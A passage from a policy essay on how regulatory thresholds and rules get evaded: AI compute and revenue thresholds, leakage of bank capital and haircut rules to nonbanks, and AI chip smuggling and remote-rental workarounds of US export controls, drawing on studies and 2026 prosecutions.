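A law that requires both high compute and high revenue covers fewer companies than one that requires high compute alone, and raising the revenue threshold narrows coverage further. California legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so a developer with revenue of $300 million now avoids the heavier duties. Adding an alternative condition widens coverage. If the law covered developers above the compute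 threshold that had either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, it would also include well-funded laboratories with less revenue.

Legislators can also let officials correct mistakes case by case. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops, describe either starting with a narrow definition and adding models to it, or starting with a broad one and letting companies earn exemptions. The EU AI Act allows both, since the Commission can designate smaller models and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. Case-by-case correction can reduce both errors at once, but officials have to judge each disputed model. That is manageable with a few leading companies, the situation regulators have implicitly assumed according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. It would be much harder with 300 models from dozens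 of developers.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's central projection is that 235 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, but that only 11 models released that year will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. Raising the threshold would keep the rules focused on frontier models. But as algorithms improve, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today, which is a reason to keep the threshold where it is or even lower it.

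California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so an outdated threshold would stay in force until the Legislature acted.

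## What financial regulation shows about rules on assets and rules on institutions

When regulators make it more expensive for banks to lend, some of the business can move to foreign banks, finance companies and investment funds, and economists have measured how much of it moves. There is less evidence on asset rules such as minimum haircuts, but it shows that borrowers look for ways around those rules too.

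### The case for using both

The traditional argument for a capital requirement concerns one bank at a time. Because the government insures deposits, depositors have little reason to care what their bank does with the money, and its managers can take risks at the taxpayer's expense. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, give the example of a bank with $100 in assets. If there is a 99.5% chance that the assets will lose no more than 6% of their value in a quarter, $6 of capital limits the chance of failure to 0.5% a quarter, or about 2% a year.

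Suppose losses then reduce the bank's capital to $4. To get back to 6%, the bank can raise $2 from investors, or sell assets and cut lending until its assets total $66.67. Either makes the bank safe again. But if many banks shrink at the same time, businesses cannot get loans, and banks that sell the same securities drive down the price. The lower price weakens other holders of those securities, who may have to sell too. Economists call this a fire sale.

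A firm that borrows heavily does not pay for the losses its forced sales would cause others, so it has too little reason to limit its borrowing. This argument does not depend on deposit insurance, so it applies equally to a hedge fund that buys securities with short-term loans. Such a fund, however, does not have to meet a bank's capital requirement.

The paper's main example is the market for asset-backed securities. A bank can pool car loans, student loans or credit-card debts and sell investors claims on the repayments. Issuers sold $238 billion of these securities in 2007, but just over $2 billion in the last quarter of 2008.

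Before the crisis, many investors bought securities with overnight loans. The haircut, the share of the price they had to put up themselves, was about 2%, so a hedge fund could buy $1 billion of securities with $20 million of its own money. During the crisis haircuts rose above 50%, even on securities with no connection to subprime mortgages. At 50% the fund needed $500 million, and it had to sell securities if it could not find the other $480 million.

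A minimum haircut in normal times would have reduced the pressure. With a minimum of 20%, the fund could have bought only $100 million of securities with its $20 million, and a rise in the haircut to 50% would have required another $30 million instead of $480 million.

Capital requirements for banks do not apply to funds that buy securitised loans, so on their own they can push loans towards those funds. If a bank has to fund 10% of a loan with capital, its owners put up $10 for every $100. If the bank turns the loan into a security and a fund buys it with a 2% haircut, the fund's owners put up only $2. Hanson and colleagues therefore proposed a minimum haircut for every holder of the security, alongside higher capital requirements for banks. The haircut would depend on the quality of the loans and on how early the holder is in line for repayment. With a 10% minimum in this example, the fund's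 owners would also have to put up $10, so moving the loan would not reduce the amount owners put up.

They expected higher capital requirements to cost the economy little. The main cost comes from tax, because companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits but not dividends. With 7% interest and a 35% tax rate, replacing debt with capital equal to 10% of a bank's assets would cost

10% × 7% × 35% ≈ 0.25%

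of those assets a year. Their higher estimate, which also allows for the loss of cheap short-term borrowing, is 0.35%. On a $200,000 loan, that is $500 to $700 a year if the bank passes on the whole cost. Many borrowers would change lenders to save that much, so a requirement that costs the economy little could still move a lot of lending.

### Activities and entities

Financial regulators usually call the two kinds of rule activity-based and entity-based, and often use the terms loosely. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) defines them by what a rule limits. An activity-based rule limits one activity and depends only on facts about that activity. For example, a cap on mortgages at 80% of a home's value depends only on the size of the loan and the value of the home. An entity-based rule limits a combination of activities in one firm. A bank's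 capital requirement is entity-based because it compares what the bank lends with how it funds itself.

| Rule | Type | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a mortgage as a share of the home's value | Activity-based | The loan and the home |
| Margin on derivatives (money set aside against losses on a trade) | Activity-based | The trades and market conditions |
| Minimum bank capital | Entity-based | The bank's capital and risk-weighted assets |
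| Capital surcharge for the most important banks | Entity-based | The same, plus the harm the bank's failure could do |
| Liquidity requirement for an investment fund | Entity-based | The fund's whole balance sheet |

Official descriptions of rules as activity-based or entity-based can be misleading. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, describes its approach to investment funds as activity-based, but Borio and colleagues point out that important rules for these funds are entity-based because they apply to each fund's balance sheet.

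The right kind of rule depends on the source of the risk. Suppose a rule caps mortgages at 80% of a home's value, and two lenders make identical 30-year loans at that limit. One funds them with 30-year bonds and the other with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. Both comply with the cap, but only the lender with deposits can suffer a run. Because the mortgages are identical, regulators need a rule about the lender to address that risk. A payment company, by contrast, can be solvent and still leave its customers unable to pay anyone if its computers fail. More capital would do little to prevent that, but a technical standard for payments might.

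Most rules meant to keep the financial system stable are entity-based, because the main danger is the combination of heavy borrowing and assets that are hard to sell. Borio and colleagues still recommend pairing them with rules on assets where possible, such as a capital requirement for banks together with a cap on mortgages.

They also qualify the popular slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation". If one technology company handles most of a country's payments, its failure would do more harm than a small competitor's, so even an activity-based rule may need to be stricter for the large company. *Fintech regulation* (2021), also published by the Bank for International Settlements, similarly argues for more entity-based rules as large technology companies move into finance.

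A diagram by IMF staff (2014) shows why each kind of rule is incomplete. It combines three types of firm with four activities, for 12 combinations. A rule for one type of firm covers four of them, and a rule for one activity covers three. Business can escape a rule for banks by moving to a nonbank, or a rule for one kind of transaction by taking a different form.

### When avoidance is cheaper than compliance

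The easier a rule is to avoid, the less strict it can usefully be. Kinda Hachem, an adviser at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, summarises a model of this problem in Liberty Street Economics' *How Shadow Banking Reshapes the Optimal Mix of Regulation* (2025). In the model, banks hold too little cash because each ignores how its forced sales affect the others. The regulator sets a minimum, but a bank can avoid it by moving some of its funding into a separate off-balance-sheet vehicle. To persuade creditors to move, the bank must offer them something extra, such as higher interest. Society gains nothing from this arrangement, so the regulator should set the minimum low enough that avoiding it would cost the bank more than it would save.

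Suppose a bank loses 3 cents a year on every dollar it keeps in cash instead of lending. A rule that it keep at least 10% of its funding in cash then costs it 30 cents per $100 of funding. If moving that $100 off the balance sheet costs 50 cents, the bank will comply. With a 20% minimum, complying costs 60 cents, so the bank will move the funding. The regulator therefore cannot usefully require more than about 17%.

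To find that point, the regulator has to know what avoidance costs. If it believed the cost was 80 cents, it might set the minimum at 25%, and banks would move their funding instead of holding more cash. Hachem finds that avoidance becomes much harder to rule out when banks know these costs better than the regulator does, which is probably usual.

Rules that take effect only in a crisis are even harder to protect in the model. Hachem tests this with bonds that turn into shares when a bank gets into trouble, so investors absorb some of the losses. Capital rules in many European countries treat these bonds favourably. Banks that issued more of them also provided more credit lines, and price movements suggest that the credit lines partly insured investors against the conversion. This evidence is indirect, but if the interpretation is right, the bank would lose some of the bonds' protection when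 it needed it.

### Foreign branches in Britain

The best measurement of leakage from a bank rule comes from Britain. In the years before the financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the country's financial regulator, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it regulated. The ratios ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%. They applied to British banks and to foreign banks' British subsidiaries, but not to foreign banks' branches in Britain, which followed their home countries' capital rules, typically a uniform 8%.

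*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used confidential data on 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches from 1998 to 2007, including 132 changes in individual banks' requirements.

It is hard to separate the effect of the requirement from everything else that affects lending. If the regulator had raised a bank's requirement because its loans were going bad, the bank might have lent less anyway. But the FSA based its decisions mainly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting procedures, and changes in the requirements were almost unrelated to recent changes in loan losses. The study also controls for customers' demand for loans, using employment growth in the industries that each bank served. Aiyar and colleagues make a strong case, though they accept that they cannot definitively rule out other explanations.

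An inquiry into the failure of Northern Rock, a British bank, found that supervisors did not have to include a developed financial analysis in the material for their risk reviews. This was a weakness in British supervision, because such an analysis would have covered the bank's growth and its reliance on funding from financial markets.

When a regulated bank's minimum requirement rose by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%, its lending fell by about 7%. Meanwhile, foreign branches that lent to the same industries increased their lending by about 3% for each 1% reduction in lending by the regulated banks.

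The branches were much smaller, so this did not make up the whole difference. The average regulated bank had £9.5 billion in lending and the average branch £630 million. A 1% cut by the banks and a 3% increase by the branches come to

104 × £9.5 billion × 1% ≈ £9.9 billion less from the banks;

173 × £0.63 billion × 3% ≈ £3.3 billion more from the branches.

Aiyar and colleagues estimate that the branches replaced 32.9% of the lost lending, leaving about two-thirds of the rule's effect in place.

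The figure depends on both the size of the group outside the rule and how strongly that group responds. If the branches had been twice as large and had responded in the same proportion, leakage would have been about two-thirds. Aiyar and colleagues therefore warn against applying their estimate to other countries or to Britain in later years.

Total leakage was probably higher than a third, because companies could also borrow from banks abroad or sell bonds. Aiyar and colleagues expect these routes to matter less, since a lender often needs local knowledge of its borrowers. In early work, they found signs that banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain moved loans from the regulated subsidiary to the branch. This effect was larger than the leakage between unrelated firms.

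Regulators have since agreed on a partial remedy in Basel III, an international agreement on bank rules. It lets a country require extra capital when lending grows too fast, and other countries' regulators should then apply the same increase to their own banks' loans there. If Britain raised this requirement by one percentage point, a French bank would need the extra capital for its British loans even if it made them through a branch. The rule still applies to the bank, but the amount of capital required depends on where the bank lends.

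The British banks mostly met higher requirements by reducing their assets, and the study found no significant increase in the capital they held. US regulators avoided this in 2009, when they tested whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession and told those that fell short how many dollars of capital to raise, which the banks could not do by shrinking. The banks raised nearly $60 billion in new shares within a few weeks, and more than $125 billion by the end of the year.

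### Mortgages and company loans in the United States

Lenders that do not take insured deposits, often called shadow banks, nearly doubled their share of new US home mortgages between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) examines how much of this growth was due to regulation. It considers four sources of added burden on banks: capital requirements, the treatment of rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over mortgages, and a change of supervisor for some lenders. Each affected some parts of the country more than others. Banks reduced their lending more where the burden had grown more, and shadow banks replaced part of that lending.

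Comparing places helps to separate the effect of regulation from changes that affected the whole country, but Buchak and colleagues needed a model of the mortgage market to explain shadow banks' total growth. Using it, they attribute about 60% of that growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others and appeared to offer a better service, so some borrowers were not just looking for the cheapest loan.

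Estimates of how much regulation and technology each contributed to the growth in shadow banking depend on the model. A 2017 draft attributed up to 55% of the growth to regulation and 35% to technology, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*.

The 60% figure is the share of shadow banks' lending growth that regulation explains. It doesn't measure leakage, which is the share of banks' lending cuts that shadow banks replaced. Suppose shadow banks' lending grew by $100 billion, of which regulation caused $60 billion. Leakage would be 75% if the new rules had led banks to cut lending by $80 billion, but 30% if the cut had been $200 billion.

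Mortgages may also be easier to move than most loans. According to Chicago Booth's article, online lenders rely almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. A lender that can sell its loans quickly needs little capital of its own.

Banks can also sell a loan after making it, which ends their capital requirement for it. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) studies how often this happens with large corporate loans shared by several lenders, using a confidential US government register of who held each share of a loan every year from 1993 to 2014.

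The study compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year, so differences between borrowers cannot explain the result. Banks whose capital had weakened were more likely to sell their shares. The effect was strongest for loans that borrowers had stopped repaying properly, which require banks to hold more capital. When the average capital of a loan's banks was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) lower, the share held by nonbanks was 3.25 percentage points higher. Nonbanks held about 23% on average.

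Weak capital might be a sign of other problems at a bank, so Irani and colleagues also looked at banks that the US version of Basel III had unexpectedly left short of capital for reasons unrelated to their company loans. Those banks sold more loans too, and nonbanks bought many of them.

The sales had consequences in the 2008 crisis. Loans with more nonbank funding were less likely to be renewed, and borrowers did not make up the difference with other loans of this kind. The prices of these loans also fell further, and a nonbank share one standard deviation higher before the crisis accounted for about 19% of the average fall in loan prices. The effects were worst when the holders were brokers, hedge funds and others whose own funding could disappear quickly. Irani and colleagues do not conclude that nonbank lending is harmful overall, since it may make credit cheaper in normal times.

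US regulators' 2013 guidance on leveraged lending had a similar result. The regulators told banks to apply stricter standards to leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. The guidance concerned one type of loan but applied only to banks. Irani and colleagues report that Kim, Plosser and Santos found in 2018 that nonbanks moved into this lending, possibly with money borrowed from banks. If so, banks still bore part of the risk indirectly. Borio and colleagues mention the same weakness in caps on mortgages, which often apply only to banks.

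US banks were much stronger when the pandemic disrupted financial markets in spring 2020 than they had been in 2008. Metrick and Tarullo (2021) credit stricter bank rules with making banks a source of stability that spring. But those rules had not made the rest of the financial system safe. Nonbanks were so vulnerable that the Federal Reserve felt it had to use its emergency powers to support many markets.

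### Who measures the risk

A capital requirement also depends on how accurately someone measures the risk of a bank's assets. Basel II, an earlier agreement that took effect in Europe from 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. A lower estimate meant a lower risk weight, so the bank needed less capital.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested the result in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). German banks introduced their models in stages, so the paper could compare loans made under the new and old approaches. The models predicted fewer defaults than occurred. Loans under the new approach had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than the models indicated.

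Letting someone other than the bank measure the risk, an obvious remedy, can also go wrong. In November 2001 US regulators linked the risk weights of certain securities to the grades that credit-rating agencies gave them. The securities were claims on pools of loans without government backing. For those with the top two grades, the weight fell from 100% to 20%. At a capital requirement of 8%, a bank that had needed $8 of capital for $100 of these securities now needed $1.60.

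Miller, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a US research institute, found that large banking groups active in this market then increased their holdings of the highly rated securities, while smaller groups' holdings changed little. After early 2008, groups with securities of this general type also moved closer to default than other groups did. The large groups might have bought more of them anyway, but a low risk weight makes an asset more attractive to a bank, so banks will tend to accumulate the assets whose risk the rules underestimate.

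### Size thresholds and lists

Regulators apply the strictest bank rules only to large banks, so lawmakers and regulators have to define "large". In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for many of the stricter US standards, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed its own requirements for many banks below the largest. Silicon Valley Bank benefited from these changes. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and it failed in March 2023 after a run by depositors.

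In a review published the following month, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers for failing to control basic risks, and its own supervisors for acting too slowly on problems they had found. It also concluded that lighter standards and less assertive supervision had contributed to the bank's failure. Stricter standards apply only after a transition period, and the bank had grown so fast that they did not yet fully apply to it. Nobody can know whether the old rules would have saved the bank, given how slowly its supervisors acted.

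Regulators can also choose companies by name. After the 2008 crisis, Congress allowed the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, to place important nonbanks under stricter supervision. Its list never had more than four companies. The council removed GE Capital in 2016, the insurer AIG in 2017 and the insurer Prudential in 2018. By October 2018 this supervision had effectively ended, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Dismantling Nonbank SIFI Regulation Is a Serious Mistake* (2018).

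Removal from a list can be a sign of success if a company has become smaller or simpler. But the Treasury Secretary of the time preferred rules for activities, which the council can only recommend to other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* reports that the council had used this power only once, in 2012, when it recommended changes to the rules for money market funds. The responsible agency adopted reforms in 2014. The government had therefore given up rules for institutions without a reliable way to introduce rules for activities.

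### Margin rules for shares

The United States has limited borrowing against shares since the 1930s, after the 1929 crash. If the minimum margin is 50%, an investor who buys $100,000 of shares may borrow at most $50,000 against them. The margin is equivalent to a haircut and appears to be a pure asset rule, since it depends on the shares and not on the buyer.

The Federal Reserve needed several regulations to limit borrowing against shares. Regulation T covers loans from brokers. If it were the only rule, an investor could pledge the same shares to a bank and borrow more, so Regulation U covers banks and other lenders. Regulation X applies to borrowers, mainly to stop Americans from avoiding the limits by borrowing abroad. All three concern the same asset, but a government can only enforce rules against people and firms, so the Federal Reserve had to identify each group that might take part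 in a loan.

Even then, the rules did not cover every way to pay for shares. The investor in the example could borrow $50,000 against the shares and another $50,000 against a house, buying the shares entirely with borrowed money. Constancio (2016), then vice-president of the European Central Bank, said critics had identified this kind of substitution as a key flaw in Regulation T.

From 1947 to 1974 the Federal Reserve often changed the minimum margin, which let researchers study its effects. Constancio described the evidence that it curbed excessive borrowing and share price volatility as "at best mixed." This could be because investors borrowed in other ways, or because borrowing against shares has only a small influence on their price. The record does not show how much borrowing moved elsewhere.

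Rules for other products can lead to the same kind of substitution. Irani and colleagues cite a study by Elliehausen and Hannon of a US law that restricted how credit-card companies manage their risks. Under the law, some people who would have used bank credit cards borrowed from consumer finance companies instead.

### Minimum haircuts since the crisis

The closest thing to the haircut proposal by Hanson and colleagues is a set of international recommendations from the FSB. They set minimum haircuts for certain loans backed by securities, including repurchase agreements, in which a borrower sells a security and promises to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. As the law firm William Fry (2019) explains, they also cover margin loans, which banks and brokers make to clients who want to increase the size of their investments.

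The recommendations leave out a large part of the market. They do not apply to loans backed by government securities, loans to banks or brokers, or transactions that go through a central clearing house. They therefore cover a hedge fund that borrows from a bank against company bonds, but not a broker that borrows against the same bonds. The reasons for these exemptions are that government bonds are usually safe, banks and brokers already have to meet capital rules, and clearing houses set their own margins. But whether the minimum applies then depends partly on who the borrower is, which Hanson and colleagues wanted to avoid.

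The minimum haircuts bind lenders only where national authorities adopt them, and adoption has been slow. The FSB published its framework and timetable in 2015 and extended the deadlines in July 2019, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Stability Board Delays Implementation Deadlines for Minimum Haircut Standards* (2019). Because of the delay, researchers have had little opportunity to measure how well such rules work or how much activity escapes them.

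Where nobody sets a minimum, haircuts tend to be lowest before a crisis. According to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, lenders' models usually base haircuts and margins on how much prices have been moving. In calm markets, haircuts fall and investors can borrow more. When prices drop, haircuts rise and lenders ask for more collateral, so investors may have to sell. Borio and colleagues report that margin requirements for derivatives had a similar effect in March 2020, leading each firm to protect its own cash in ways that hurt the market as a whole.

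An asset rule can make a crisis worse if it tightens at the wrong time. Constancio wanted regulators to have the power to set margins and haircuts themselves, so that they could raise them in good times. They would have to recognise a boom while it was happening, a problem they also face when adjusting bank capital.

### Splitting cash transactions

A rule that applies above a certain amount gives people a reason to stay below it. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, with exemptions for other banks, government bodies, listed companies and some regular business customers. Someone with $27,000 in cash can avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000 on different days or at different banks. Drug dealers and others did this so often in the early years of the rule that in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report.

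Banks must also add up a customer's cash transactions over a single day and report suspicious patterns below the threshold. These measures make splitting transactions riskier, but they also make the rule for cash depend much more on information about people. The basic duty depends mainly on the size of one transaction, but a bank that wants to detect splitting also has to know what else the customer has done and sometimes why.

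The law against splitting transactions also catches some people who earned their money legally, such as a shopkeeper who keeps deposits small to avoid the paperwork. The reports cover many harmless transactions, because $10,000 buys much less than it did when the rule began in the 1970s.

### Lending and rare disasters

The three main studies of bank rules are often cited together, but they measure different things.

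| Study | Rule or pressure on banks | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiyar and colleagues | Capital requirements in Britain | Share of the cut in lending that foreign branches replaced | About 33% |
| Buchak and colleagues | Several new burdens on US mortgage lenders | Share of shadow banks' growth that regulation explains | About 60% |
| Irani and colleagues | Low capital at US banks | Increase in nonbanks' share of a company loan | 3.25 percentage points |

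Only the British result measures leakage. It shows that a rule for institutions can keep most of its effect even when competitors outside the rule respond strongly. The American studies confirm that, in other markets, business moves to nonbanks, but they don't measure how much of the rules' intended effect was lost.

The history of margin rules and cash reports shows that people can get around asset rules by changing the form or size of a transaction, but there is no comparable figure for the share of the effect that is lost. A minimum haircut would prevent the avoidance that Irani and colleagues studied, since it would still apply after the bank sold the loan. It might allow other kinds, and the evidence does not show that it would lose less of its effect overall than a capital requirement.

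Economists can study leakage in lending because there are many loans and regulators change the rules fairly often. Financial crises are harder to study because they are much rarer and governments intervene in them. Banks did well in the spring of 2020, for example, but the Federal Reserve was supporting the markets around them, so it is hard to tell how they would have done without that support.

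The share of lending that escapes a rule also differs from the share of risk that escapes. If the new lenders are well run and well funded, a third of the lending may carry much less than a third of the original risk. If they depend on overnight loans, it may carry more, as with the company loans that nonbanks held in 2008.

Average leakage is least informative about harm that a single firm could cause. Preventing nine-tenths of a certain kind of risky loan probably prevents most of the losses from those loans, but if ten firms could each cause a catastrophe, a rule that covers nine of them still leaves one that can. None of these studies measures how much that would matter.

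## How rules on chips, workloads and developers are evaded

A broker who lies about where a server is going breaks an export rule, while a company that rents the same server in a country where this is legal may defeat the rule's purpose without breaking it. A rule can also become less effective when nobody is trying to avoid it. If a better training method lets developers build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, a compute threshold may stop covering that model even though every developer reports honestly. More investigators would help catch the broker, but addressing the rental would require a wider rule, and addressing the better training method would require a revised threshold.

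### Smuggling prosecutions

By November 2026, prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The chips were allegedly worth billions of dollars.

The largest case involves people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went on to China in about three weeks in spring 2025.

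To hide this, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors, and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who only counts servers and reads their labels can therefore get a false result. A timed location check would be harder to pass with replicas, because they have no chip to sign the reply.

The contractor pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager was a fugitive in March. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

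In late September 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of a small Californian computer company with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. He allegedly gave manufacturers papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not then require a licence, and sent the servers on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, but the authorities did not arrest him until 1 October 2026.

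Some attempts fail earlier, when the seller checks the buyer. In another 2026 case, prosecutors accused three people of trying to buy chips for China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the buyers had failed its checks and received no processors from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts about 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case. It lists far fewer in the American prosecutions of 2025: 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case, about 1,600 in the ALX Solutions case and 400 older A100s in the Janford Realtor case. Smugglers may have become more ambitious, or investigators may have become better at finding large schemes.

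### How much smuggling goes unseen

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with indictments and news reports, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as missing or allegedly diverted. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for unreported smuggling.

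That last adjustment affects the estimate most. If 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in known cases reached China, and known cases make up 25% of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. The total is 1.5 million if known cases make up 10%, and 250,000 if they make up 60%. Epoch AI's central assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The assumption is rough, as shown by the range Epoch AI gives for it, which is 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a note.

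Nearly 90% of the documented total comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China or may be somewhere else, so Epoch AI's model allows for Megaspeed having diverted none. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025. The US Justice and Commerce Departments described a criminal investigation in their statement of 17 November 2026 but announced no charges.

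The other method estimates the number of smuggled chips from sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. With 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, the total would be 120,000. Some users probably arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through sellers, which would raise the total to about 146,000.

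For both years together, the central estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents based on known cases and 700,000 based on the Chinese market. Both methods rely partly on the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Other published estimates are not fully independent either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, used that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used part of it for its market method. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates would share the error.

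China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade figures also differ for legitimate reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a third country.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, counted only chips explicitly mentioned in official documents and trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the real flow. There is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but the published totals depend mostly on assumptions about what investigators have missed.

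### Legal use of chips abroad

None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. In October 2023 BIS banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that renting appeared to be legal, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet the demand.

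In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with data to train AI models in local data centres and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Senator Maria Cantwell later cited reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance had also trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

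When BIS restricted large rentals in November 2026, it also claimed that the 2023 rule already covered them. If that is right, companies that thought they had found a legal alternative had been breaking the rule for up to three years. A company could reply that the rule's text never mentioned rentals, and that BIS had said in 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's limits on such services. Until a court decides, it remains unclear whether these companies legally avoided the 2023 rule or broke it.

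The new rule also requires a licence when somebody uses the chips to train or supply models for companies from China and the other listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule simply by paying a foreign developer to do the training.

Closing the rental market could increase smuggling, much as stricter capital rules in Britain moved some lending to foreign branches. Smuggled chips often cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which a company has little reason to pay if it can rent the same chips legally. In April 2025 the US restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips in the following three months. Demand for the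 best chips was also rising, so the restriction may explain only part of the smuggling.

Some chips change hands inside the United States before they go abroad. American companies with Chinese owners acquired advanced Nvidia chips, and some then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Such transfers were not necessarily illegal, but they show why an export control can miss a buyer's connections, since it normally takes effect only when the chips leave the country.

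### Improving detection

A smuggling scheme needs people to place orders, write false documents and move heavy equipment, and any of them might report it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay them to do so. Anyone whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

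BIS would have to open a secure website for reports within 120 days of the bill becoming law. It would investigate credible reports within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawfully reporting violations. The bill went to the House after the Senate vote and will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

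Because awards would come from fines collected, the bill would work best when a large company had broken the rules. An employee of a foreign shell company might give excellent information and receive nothing, because the shell had no money to pay a fine. A guaranteed minimum award would solve this, but the government would have to fund it from other sources and check for false claims.

Governments in the countries that chips pass through can also help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Investigators could compare these figures with Nvidia's sales records. If a company imported 10,000 processors but its data centre used only enough electricity for 3,000, investigators would have a reason to visit the site.

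BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, National Law Review reports. False records may not prevent a shipment, but they give prosecutors evidence later. Catching a regular smuggler can also reveal earlier shipments, though by then the chips are already in use. Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illegal goods partly because earlier shipments can be discovered this way.

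### Dividing a training run

Developers can hide part of a training run more easily than smugglers can move servers. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical system for checking the training compute that developers report. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations but reported 9 × 10^25 would be breaking the law, but a developer could also reach a lower figure by interpreting an unclear rule to exclude failed runs and synthetic data.

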